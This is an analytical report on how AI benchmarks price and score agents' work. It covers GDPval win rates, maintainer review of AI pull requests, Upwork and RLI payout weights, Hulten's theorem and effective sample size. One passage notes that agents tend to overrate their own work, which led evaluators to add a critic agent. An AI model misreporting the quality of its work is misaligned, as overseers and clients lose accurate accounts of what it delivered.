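The speed-up is now 2.17, nearly twice as large, and the time saved on each task rises from 44 minutes to 218. With the lower estimate of 71%, the speed-up is 1.75. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of the task at $361 and of the check at $86, so the cost of the work falls by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.18 under the original win rate.

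The larger gain comes partly from accepting lower quality. In roughly 29% of cases (48% of the 61% that GPT-5 did not win), the expert would use a deliverable weaker than a professional's, and the formula gives it the same value as a strong one. That may be fine for an internal memo, but less so for a bid that must beat a competitor's.

Patwardhan and colleagues also model an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. Under this approach, GPT-5's speed-up is 1.39, and it would be about 2.9 if 82% of attempts were usable. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. But a model that misreads a request once may well misread it again, although an expert could improve the instructions after each failure.

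#### Repairs and missed errors

The formula gives no value to a deliverable that needs repair. In *Research Update* (2025), staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reviewed 15 code changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. None was ready to use. The four that passed the projects' automated tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had formatting faults or missing documentation. Yet the staff estimated that a person could fix each of these four in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took.

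If experts could repair GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval in a third of the time needed to start again, the speed-up would be about 2.1x, without accepting weaker work. This figure is only illustrative, because four code changes are a tiny sample, METR calls its time estimates very rough, and a badly reasoned legal memo may be harder to fix than code that lacks documentation.

The most serious omission is the cost of errors that the expert's check does not catch, because the formula assumes that the check always separates good work from bad. The severity ratings make it possible to estimate how much this matters. If 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic and none of its wins were, about 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic, or one in 55. The expected damage per task is then

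0.018 × m × D

where m is the share of catastrophic deliverables that the check misses and D is the damage each one does. With 82% of deliverables usable, the AI saves about $209 per task. If the check misses one catastrophic deliverable in ten, that saving disappears when each causes more than about $115,000 of damage. If the check misses half of them, $23,000 is enough. A muddled sales forecast will rarely cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis can.

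People make catastrophic mistakes too, but nobody rated the severity of the mistakes in the professionals' deliverables. A fair comparison would use the difference between the AI's rate of catastrophic mistakes and the professionals' rate. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time normally spent checking a professional's work, which makes the AI look worse than it should.

### Maintainers judging code that passes its tests

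Software provides the best evidence on acceptance, because open-source projects record their decisions. A contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and the maintainers who run the project merge it into the code, ask for revisions or reject it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI fixes real problems reported by users and automated tests check the result. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them.

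METR used that 68% as the human standard, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes only broke the project's style rules, while others failed to fix the problem or damaged other code. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a change succeeded if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being ready. The results were very similar, so fussiness about final details does not seem to explain the gap. About 85% of the human changes met roughly the looser standard.

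The 68% acceptance rate is also a reason to be cautious about hypothetical acceptance in general. Maintainers had accepted all 47 human changes when the decision was real, but reviewers turned down about 15 of them when it was hypothetical. The reviewers were working without their usual automated checks and lost nothing by asking for another revision. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%, so the true value behind an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

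Nobody has measured a similar human acceptance rate for the RLI, because its graders use the professional's deliverable as the reference and never judge it as an anonymous submission. If blinded graders accepted only 68% of the professionals' deliverables, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about 23% of the human rate. Overly demanding graders distort GDPval's results less, because they are equally demanding of both deliverables.

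METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after a review.

### When the decision is real

Real decisions about AI code look more favourable. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes. Maintainers therefore accepted 46% of all the pull requests as submitted and another 38% after revision.

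A benchmark that allows one attempt would count only the 46%. The samples are too different to compare this figure with METR's finding that about half of the test-passing changes were acceptable. Developers chose which tasks to give Claude Code and could discard bad results before anyone else saw them, so the 83.8% describes developers working with an AI, not the AI alone.

Merge rates also vary widely between agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. The rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which analyses the same number of pull requests, reports that Codex wrote 21,799 of them. Without Codex, the overall merge rate would be about 51%.

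These figures are not a reliable ranking of quality. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour, while half of those on Copilot's came within 13 hours. A quick decision can mean that the work was obviously good, that it was small, or that nobody looked closely.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) provides evidence for the last possibility. It examines changes by coding agents that were meant to make software run faster, and compares acceptance with each project's earlier treatment of agents' work:

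| Share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged | Share of new fixes it accepted |
|---|---|
| At most 40% | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 57% |
| Over 90% | 84% |

In the projects with the highest acceptance rates, maintainers merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merged fixes had no third-party review. Merging a fix without such a review is still a real decision with consequences, but it is weak evidence of whether the code would pass one.

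The table alone does not prove that projects' merging habits drive their decisions, because projects that rarely merge agents' work may receive worse work. A comparison of Copilot fixes that received no comments makes the role of habits more plausible. Projects merged 41 of these fixes and rejected 70. The two groups had similar descriptions, claims and amounts of changed code, but the merged fixes came from projects that merged an average of 77% of agents' work, against 45% for the rejected fixes. The code could still have differed in quality.

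Rejection is an equally imperfect signal of quality, because a good fix can go unmerged when someone else has already submitted the same one. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes earlier research in which people read through rejected agent pull requests. Most were rejected because reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed.

### Upwork's jobs and the missing client

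Upwork has records that could connect AI work to paying clients, but its main study does not make that connection. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 322 jobs that Upwork clients had already paid freelancers to do. Other freelancers wrote a rubric for each job and judged the AI's deliverable against it. An agent counted as completing a job if its deliverable met every criterion marked critical or important.

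On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. A round of feedback from the freelancers raised all three rates. Upwork chose simple, fixed-price jobs with clear requirements, and it says such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of the services it sells.

The clients had paid for the freelancers' work and never saw what the AI made. The completion rate therefore uses a rubric to estimate whether a client would have accepted the AI's work. The sample rubrics that Upwork published suggest that this method can fail acceptable work and pass unacceptable work. In one job, a client wanted a 500-word medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later. The rubric requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat" and several mentions of a particular doctor. These criteria seem to describe one finished post rather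 than the client's request, so an acceptable post with another title would fail. None of the nine criteria requires the medical information to be correct.

Yi and colleagues also offer a way to decide whether a more reliable but more expensive method is worth its price. If a method succeeds with probability s, costs c and produces work worth V to the client, its expected net value is

s × V − c

For example, if an AI costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, while an AI with a human reviewer costs $51 and succeeds 90% of the time, the reviewer is worth paying for when the job is worth more than $500 (the extra $50 divided by the extra 10 percentage points). Like GDPval's formula, this one treats a failure as worth nothing. It leaves out the damage done by failures that go unnoticed. Including that damage would make the reviewer worth paying for on much cheaper jobs.

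### What a paying client would add

None of these studies had clients pay for an AI's deliverable and decide whether to accept it. Studies of merged code come closest, but maintainers usually pay nothing for a contribution and instead risk having to look after bad code for years.

A trial with paying clients would capture parts of commissioned work that a single verdict leaves out, such as the revisions clients often require before accepting a deliverable. One condition Yi and colleagues found in Upwork job posts required the freelancer to replace invalid email addresses before payment. An AI whose first spreadsheet contains ten bad addresses would fail a one-attempt test, but it could satisfy a client with that condition by correcting them when asked.

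Deadlines can make weaker work more valuable than better work. One Upwork client needed a set of booking-app screens immediately. An agent that delivers adequate screens in 20 minutes may suit that client better than a designer who delivers excellent ones in two days, but a grader who compares only the finished files will prefer the designer's.

**Trust** also affects what a client accepts. The medical blog's client wanted to start with one post to see whether the writer suited a full-time role, so accepting the post would also have been a decision about future work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects accepted 37% of an agent's fixes if they had never seen that agent before, and 70% if they had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. Earned trust may explain part of that difference, although agents probably also get more work from projects where they do well.

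Actual acceptance would still be a flawed measure of quality. Many clients hire a professional because they lack the skill, which also makes them bad at spotting faults. A homeowner can tell whether a bathroom render looks attractive but probably not whether the plan leaves room for the pipes. Clients may also accept disappointing work because a dispute over $100 is not worth an afternoon, or because they have no time to hire someone else. Others refuse good work because their plans have changed or they hope to pay less.

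A useful trial would therefore have to record more than the client's decision. Clients could commission real jobs and receive work from either an AI or a professional, without knowing which, and with the same right to request revisions in either case. The researchers would count the revisions, have an independent expert inspect the accepted work, and ask the clients some months later whether they had used it and what had gone wrong. Without this follow-up, the trial could count a spreadsheet as a success even though its totals were typed in and would not update when someone changed an assumption.

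## Weighting tasks by their market price

A payout-weighted score is useful only if price is a sensible measure of how much a task should count. Price carries some information about economic value, but it is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. In the existing benchmarks, a few expensive tasks would also largely determine the score.

### Where the prices come from

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, reports its results in dollars. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, 2025) describes it as a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork with total payouts of over $1 million. In some tasks, worth up to $32,000, the model fixes a bug or builds a feature, and automated tests check the code. In others, it acts as a manager and must pick the same technical proposal as the original hiring manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming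 tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, for a score of about $403,000, the sum of the payouts attached to those tasks.

For the RLI, Mazeika and colleagues asked professionals what they had earned for each project, or what they would consider a fair price for redoing it from scratch. If someone gave a range, the team took the midpoint. They got prices for 95% of the projects and did not adjust them for inflation, though most projects with a known date were less than five years old. The team also added 33 projects by people who had put their work online, and some of those prices may be estimates that no client paid.

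Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each price in GDPval by multiplying the task's estimated hours by the median US hourly wage for the occupation, so the prices are not actual payments. Within one occupation, price therefore depends only on estimated hours. A contract that takes a partner at a leading law firm five hours has the same price as one that takes a recent graduate five hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what their very experienced experts would cost. The hours are also uncertain. For the same 220 tasks, the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours in its summary statistics but 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, in its calculation of time savings.

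Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, used prices less directly tied to the market, estimating them with a statistical model. They turned job postings from Freelancer.com into 1,115 short programming exercises and predicted a price for each one from the posting's skill tags, such as "excel" or "machine learning". One client wanted a machine learning algorithm developed inside a mobile app. Noever and McKee reduced jobs like this to a core task, such as writing one algorithm, but the price still reflected what clients pay for the full job.

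Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, "earned" $1.52 million of about $1.6 million on this test, or 95%. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 40% on SWE-Lancer. This test's totals are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, since 1,115 tasks at the stated average of $306 are worth about $341,000. The test's dollar figures mean little because the prices had almost no connection to the work the model actually did.

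### What goes into a price

A task's price is the hours worked multiplied by an hourly rate. The rate depends on how scarce the skill is, where the freelancer lives, how well each side bargains and how much the client can spend. A designer in Zurich might charge $600 for a logo that a designer in Manila would make for $100. An AI that produces an equally good logo does the same work in both cases, but it earns six times as much if the benchmark's creators happened to buy the Zurich designer's logo.

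On the RLI, price and hours have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, so hours account for about 62% of the variation in log price (0.785²). The rest comes from differences in hourly rates and from reporting errors. If prices follow the roughly log-normal pattern that Mazeika and colleagues describe, a project one standard deviation above the average for its length pays about 2.6 times as much as a typical project of that length.

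Dividing average price by average hours gives about $22 an hour for the RLI and $42 for GDPval, probably because GDPval uses US wages, while Upwork's freelancers compete internationally. Anyone who pooled the two sets of tasks and weighted them by price would count an hour of GDPval work almost twice as heavily as an hour of RLI work, even if they didn't consider it more important.

### Price as a measure of difficulty

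If expensive tasks were harder for AI, a payout-weighted score would give agents extra credit for solving harder problems. Some evidence suggests they are. GDPval's prices mostly reflect how long tasks take people, and models won less often on its longer tasks. Coding tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI. Researchers use this pattern to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete reliably.

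The Center for AI Safety tried this analysis on the RLI in July 2026, and it fitted the data poorly. Each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly as the professional's hours increased. The Center did not publish success rates by price, but price and hours are so closely related on the RLI that price is unlikely to predict difficulty much better than hours.

The RLI and GDPval results may conflict because the RLI mixes very different kinds of work. Suppose an agent completes 30% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones, and 10% of short audio projects and 5% of long ones. If 80% of the short projects are audio and 80% of the long ones are coding, the agent completes 14% of all short projects and 17% of all long ones. Longer projects would then seem slightly easier overall, even though they are harder in both fields.

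To check this explanation, the Center for AI Safety could compare short and long projects within each field, but there may not be enough data yet. Completion times are available for about 200 projects, or 84% of the total. If the team split these into four groups by length, a success rate of 15.8% in one group would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so success could decline moderately with length even though the overall trend looks flat. Still, there is no clear evidence that expensive projects on the RLI are harder for AI, so giving extra credit for completing them needs some other justification.

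### Price as a measure of economic value

The best justification comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) gives it in this form:

growth in overall productivity = sum over all industries of (M / Y) × γ

Here M is an industry's sales, Y is the economy's total output, and γ is the rate at which the industry's productivity grows. A gain or loss in productivity affects total output in proportion to how much people spend on the thing that changed. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2% (0.2 × 0.1).

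*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. The gain in GDP depends on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. A company that spends $10,000 a month on bookkeeping and $1,000 on logos would save $1,000 if AI made bookkeeping 10% cheaper, but only $100 if it made logos 10% cheaper. Bookkeeping should therefore count ten times as much as logos for this company, and weighting by money does this.

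However, the theorem supports weighting each kind of work by total spending on it, which is the price of one job multiplied by the number of jobs, not weighting each benchmark task by its own price. Clients may rarely commission a $20,000 architecture project but buy so many $30 data-entry jobs that they spend far more on data entry overall. Price weights would reproduce total spending only if the benchmark sampled each kind of job in proportion to how often clients buy it, which the RLI does not do. Mazeika and colleagues posted one job advertisement in each eligible Upwork category, so the number of projects in a category depends largely on who replied and which samples survived the filtering.

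The theorem also requires the amount saved on each task, as well as the amount spent. A payout-weighted score counts a project's whole price as savings, as if running the agent and checking its work cost nothing. On GDPval, the average task costs $361 and checking it costs $86, so even an AI that was free and made no mistakes would save at most 76% of the price.

#### Why the rule fails for large changes

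Hulten's theorem is a first-order result, so it is accurate for small changes. Large changes alter prices and spending, and therefore the weights.

Suppose a consultancy spends half its budget on drafting reports and half on meeting clients, and always needs the two in the same proportion. AI then makes drafting ten times as productive. Work that used to cost $100 now costs $55, $5 for drafting and $50 for meetings, so output per dollar rises by 82%. Applying the theorem with a fixed 50% weight for drafting would give an increase of 216% (10^0.5 ≈ 3.16). This is too high because drafting's share of costs has fallen to 9%. A further 10% cut in the cost of drafting would save 0.9% of total costs, compared with 5% at the start.

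The theorem could also underestimate the gain if the consultancy could replace most client meetings with written reports, because it would then shift its spending towards drafting.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how easily the rule can be stretched too far. It estimates the gain from AI over ten years as the share of tasks AI can automate, times the rise in productivity on those tasks, times labour's share of costs:

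0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

A rise of 175.1% is a large change. If it means that workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, the time per task falls by 64%, and putting this saving into the formula gives 7.2% instead of 19.9%. Even if AI made the labour in all these tasks free, the direct saving would be only 11.3% of costs (0.199 × 0.57). A gain of 19.9% would therefore require more than cheaper labour on the same tasks, such as a large shift of spending towards them.

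Such corrections can be large. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) explain that a first-order calculation ignores how easily buyers can substitute one thing for another and how industries depend on each other. They estimate that nonlinear effects almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output, because oil was hard to replace and its share of spending jumped when it became scarce. They also estimate that Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of spending, reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by a total of 20 percentage points.

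AI could have a similar effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both research and the production of goods. Growth in the model is still slow if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because the economy then depends on the tasks that people still do.

Payout weights are most defensible while AI does a small share of the work. When the best agent completed 2.5% of RLI projects, market prices at the time were a reasonable basis for estimating the value of that work. Hinchcliffe reports a completion rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, agents could do enough of some kinds of work to lower the market price, and the old prices would then overstate the value of each additional completed project.

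### Price as a measure of autonomy

A high price can reflect the amount of work in a job rather than how much independence it requires, so earning $1,000 does not show that an AI can work independently. For example, a client might pay $5,000 for 100 product pictures that all follow the same template, and $300 for a logo that requires the designer to work out what a vague brief means.

Prices also cover work that the benchmark has removed. A freelancer's fee normally pays for talking to the client, asking about missing files, revising the result and taking the risk that the client will reject it. The RLI team cleaned the briefs and filled the gaps before the agent started. An agent that completes a $1,000 project still gets credit for the full $1,000, although people did part of the work the fee covered.

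In SWE-Lancer's management tasks, a model earns money by choosing the right proposal, but someone else had to write the proposals, and someone still has to write the code. A model that chooses correctly 44.9% of the time may be useful, but it hasn't finished 44.9% of the jobs alone. To use earnings as a measure of autonomy, researchers would need to record what people contributed to each task and deduct the value of that work from the price.

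### What price weights did to the 2025 RLI results

The RLI's "dollars earned" is the total price of the projects an agent completed, out of a possible $143,991:

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of the money | Average price of a completed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.19% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.89% | $256 |
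| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.82% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.60% | $172 |
| GPT-5, computer use | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.60% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.36% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.15% | $105 |

The two GPT-5 rows use different scaffolds. One let the model type commands, and the other also let it operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Sonnet 4.5 earned 49% more. GPT-5 with computer use completed only two projects and earned exactly as much as Grok 4, which may be a coincidence or an error in the paper's table.

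These differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet's lead over Grok is $422, which could come from a single project. The most expensive project in the RLI cost $22,500. An agent that completed only that project would have the lowest automation rate in the table, 0.4%, but would earn 15.6% of the money, 13 times as much as Manus.

Every agent's share of the money is lower than its share of the projects, because the projects it completed cost less on average than the RLI mean of $633. This is weak evidence that agents fail at expensive work. A few very expensive projects pull the mean far above the median of $200, and if prices are log-normal, about 78% of projects cost less than the mean. The six projects Manus completed averaged $287, and by a rough calculation, six projects drawn at random would average that or less between a quarter and a third of the time. The agents also probably succeeded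 on some of the same projects, so the seven rows are not independent evidence.

### How many tasks a weighted score really uses

Weighting by price makes a score less precise, because a few expensive tasks carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give an average as precise as the weighted one.

Let p be a task's price and x the result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The payout-weighted score is

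sum of (p × x) / sum of p

If the results are independent and each has the same variance v, the variance of the score is

v × (sum of p²) / (sum of p)²

The variance of an ordinary average of m tasks is v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = (sum of p)² / (sum of p²)

For three tasks priced at $100, $100 and $1,000, the effective sample size is 1,200² / 1,020,000, or about 1.4, so the weighted score is about as uncertain as an unweighted score based on 1.4 tasks.

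Researchers can calculate the same number without knowing every price. With n tasks, the sum of p is n times the mean price, and the sum of p² is n times the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared. Substituting these gives

m = n / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the prices divided by their mean. If all tasks cost the same, CV is 0 and every task counts fully. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, 90% of the sample is in effect lost.

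Patwardhan and colleagues publish the mean and standard deviation for GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues give only the mean and median for the RLI, but if the prices are log-normal, 1 + CV² equals (mean / median)², which is (632.6 / 200)², or about 10.

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Mean price | Standard deviation | Effective number if weighted by price | Margin of error for a score of 50%, unweighted | The same, weighted |
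|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public | 220 | $398 | $599 | 67 | ±7 points | ±12 points |
| GDPval, full | 1,320 | $391 | $1,297 | 110 | ±3 points | ±9 points |
| RLI | 240 | $633 | about $1,900 | 24 | ±6 points | ±20 points |

GDPval's full set has six times as many tasks as the public one, but with price weights its effective number of tasks would be only about 1.6 times as large. This is mostly because of a single task worth $32,029, probably the one that takes 605 hours. Price weights would give this task, the most valuable in the set, so much influence that leaving it out would raise the effective number from 110 to 168, making the benchmark more precise.

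The RLI's figure of 24 effective projects is an estimate, because real prices are only roughly log-normal. Even if all the other priced projects cost the same, the $22,500 project would keep the effective number at or below 36, and this limit doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. If Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% were a payout-weighted score, its margin of error with 24 effective projects would be about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the ordinary average.

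These calculations assume that the chance of success is the same at every price. If agents fail all the expensive projects, the weighted score will be close to zero and barely vary, but the sample has too few expensive projects to establish that agents would always fail them.

Price weights reduce precision, but that is not a reason to prefer equal weights if researchers want to measure the payout-weighted score. They could avoid the loss by sampling projects in proportion to price. If they drew 240 projects from the market so that a $2,000 project was ten times as likely to be chosen as a $200 one, the unweighted success rate would estimate the payout-weighted score with the full precision of 240 projects. However, the sample would include more expensive projects, which take longer to grade and whose creators may want more money for them.

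### Autoflation and the fixed basket

Mazeika and colleagues also report a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the RLI's projects:

1 − sum of min(human cost, cheapest successful AI) / sum of human costs

For each project, the formula uses the price of the human deliverable or the cost of the cheapest AI deliverable that passed, whichever is lower. It treats the cost of a failed AI deliverable as infinite, so a project that no AI completes stays at the human price. If AI completes the two $100 tasks in the earlier example for $2 each and fails the $1,000 one, the total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,004, and autoflation is 16.3%.

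Autoflation is closer to Hulten's theorem than dollars earned is, because it subtracts what the AI cost. It also combines all the agents' results. The agents earned a total of $6,626 in 2025, so autoflation was at most 4.6%. Based on Manus's successes alone, it was about 1% or more.

But the formula leaves out the cost of failures. It assumes that a buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project. A real buyer would pay for every attempt and have to check the results. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, so at a success rate of 2.5% a buyer would have spent about $94 on attempts for each success. Checking each deliverable once, at the graders' average of 11.4 minutes and the RLI's average rate of $22 an hour, would have added about $167 per success. The total of $261 is nearly as much as the $287 that Manus's average completed project was worth.

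Failures could cost more in 2026, even though they are less common. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5's attempts cost $100 on average, each success would cost about $633, as much as the average RLI project cost. A buyer who gave Fable 5 only the kinds of work it is good at would pay much less per success.

Autoflation can also only rise as researchers add agents, because each new agent can lower the minimum but never increase it. Later results therefore can't offset a wrongly passed project. If graders had wrongly passed the $22,500 project, autoflation would have risen by more than 15 percentage points. This is one reason Mazeika and colleagues checked every success by hand.

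A deeper problem is that the projects and their human prices never change. Statistical agencies face the same difficulty when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. If the price of beef doubles, people buy more chicken, and a basket with the old amount of beef overstates how much worse off they are. Similarly, when AI makes something cheaper, people buy more of it. A company that used to commission one $200 advertisement may order 50 versions at $2 each, and a fixed set of projects leaves out the value of the other 49.

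Other changes would make autoflation too high. Freelancers who use AI may cut their price for an advertisement from $200 to $40. A client who then switches to a $2 AI version saves $38, but autoflation still records a saving of $198. The basket also gives no weight to new kinds of work, or to old kinds that take a growing share of clients' budgets because AI cannot do them. Statistical agencies deal with this by updating their baskets regularly. The RLI could add new projects with current prices each year, as long as the team also scored older agents on them to keep the results comparable.

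### Weights hidden in the choice of tasks

A score that weights every task equally still weights each field by the number of tasks the benchmark's builders give it. If 40 of 200 tasks are about law, law makes up 20% of the score, and a field with no tasks has a weight of zero.

GDPval selects occupations by their total wages, which reflect both pay and employment and so reasonably approximate the spending that Hulten's theorem requires. But the public set has five tasks for each of the 44 occupations, so an occupation with total wages of $200 billion has the same weight as one with $20 billion, and an occupation that narrowly missed selection has no weight.

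In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that it is a mistake to select tasks by share of GDP or by the US government's list of occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where highly capable models pay off most. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, quantitative trading and research on improving AI itself. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

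Hulten's theorem partly supports choosing the fields with the largest expected savings from AI. Under the theorem, a sector's contribution depends on both its size and the saving AI makes there, so a huge sector where AI saves nothing contributes nothing. But this choice depends on a forecast, and a benchmark built on that forecast cannot test whether it is right. The benchmark also cannot show how much of the economy's work AI can do, because it samples only the fields where its designers expect AI to matter most.

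The choice of fields also affects which model looks best. On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research. If the overall score is a plain average, each field makes up 9% of it, so chip design counts as much as software engineering, which employs far more people. Almost every model scores zero in both finance and law, which would make its overall score 18% lower than its average across the other nine fields. Kan and colleagues also publish results without cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended), because safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting those tasks.

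Benchmarks as a whole give software much more weight than it has in the labour market. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to employment and pay in 1,016 US occupations. The benchmarks concentrated on programming, while most jobs and economic value were in other kinds of work.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, looks for the gaps. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, had a model match the tasks in 29 benchmarks to the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, and counted an O\*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark tasks matched it. Only 924 were covered, or 4.9%, and they belonged to 208 of 923 occupations:

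| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administrative support | 21 of 51 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. That total includes driving, cooking, nursing and other physical work, so it doesn't show how much of the work AI could do is missing from benchmarks. Even among tasks that AI is likely to affect, though, coverage rises with an occupation's total wages. Benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

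The 90% figure is probably too high. Mercor left out benchmarks that models have already mastered, limited the number in each job family, and stresses that its list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete and its results provisional. The company also sells the expertise needed to build more benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps. The uneven pattern is easier to trust than the exact percentage, because the limit on each job family reduced the coverage of software, already the best-covered field.

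Price weights can correct an imbalance only between fields that a benchmark includes. If it has five tasks for legal secretaries and 50 for lawyers, researchers can give each secretarial task more weight, though this reduces the effective sample size. If it has no secretarial tasks, there is nothing to reweight. The RLI's exclusion of writing could therefore matter more than the choice between counting projects and counting dollars. Suppose writing would have made up 10% of the projects, and Fable 5 could complete 80% of the writing projects. Including writing would then have raised Fable 5's automation rate from 15.8% to about 22%, whatever the price of the other projects.

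## Scores that leave out tools, budget and human help

Suppose that two AI agents each earn $1,000 on a freelance marketplace. The first gets a client's message exactly as the client wrote it and delivers work that the client accepts. The second has help: a person picks a job that suits the agent, rewrites the client's message as a clear brief and corrects the first draft. Someone who sees only the payouts might reason as follows:

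1. Both agents earned $1,000.
2. Agents that earn the same amount can do the same amount of work without people.
3. So the two agents are equally autonomous.

A payout doesn't show what the agent could have earned alone, because the client pays for the deliverable no matter who contributed to it. Subtracting the cost of the help doesn't fully solve the problem. If a person spent four hours at $50 an hour correcting the agent's draft for a $1,000 job, the agent's share would seem to be $800. But if the client would have rejected the uncorrected draft, the agent would have earned nothing alone. Only a second run without the help can show what the agent would have earned.

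Win rates and automation rates have the same weakness. At least five inputs besides the model can raise a score:

| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Software lets the model open a 3D file and look at it from several angles |
| Computing budget | The agent can work for 24 hours instead of one |
| Context in the brief | A note says which of ten spreadsheets has the right sales figures |
| Choice of task | A person gives the agent only the kinds of jobs it usually does well |
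| Correction during or after the work | An editor fixes a wrong total before the client sees it |

### How the RLI's setup changed

The best automation rate on the RLI rose from 2.5% in 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, but the agents also had much better working conditions by then. Mazeika and colleagues describe the first setup and the Center for AI Safety the second:

| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
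| Scaffold | OpenHands or Scale AI's own scaffold; Manus and ChatGPT agent used theirs | Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's |
| Time | One hour by default for the computer-use agent | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never over $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Command line or remote desktop, with image, speech and video generators for some agents | Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
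| Graphics processor | None described | An Nvidia A100 where the project needs one |
| Checking | Up to the agent, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to inspect its files | A separate critic agent reviews the work and sends it back |

The Center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center says this improves results but gives no figures.

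The $2.34 and the $150 are not directly comparable, because one is an average and the other is a limit. The Center does not report what the agents spent in 2026, and it leaves the question of how spending affects the score to future work.

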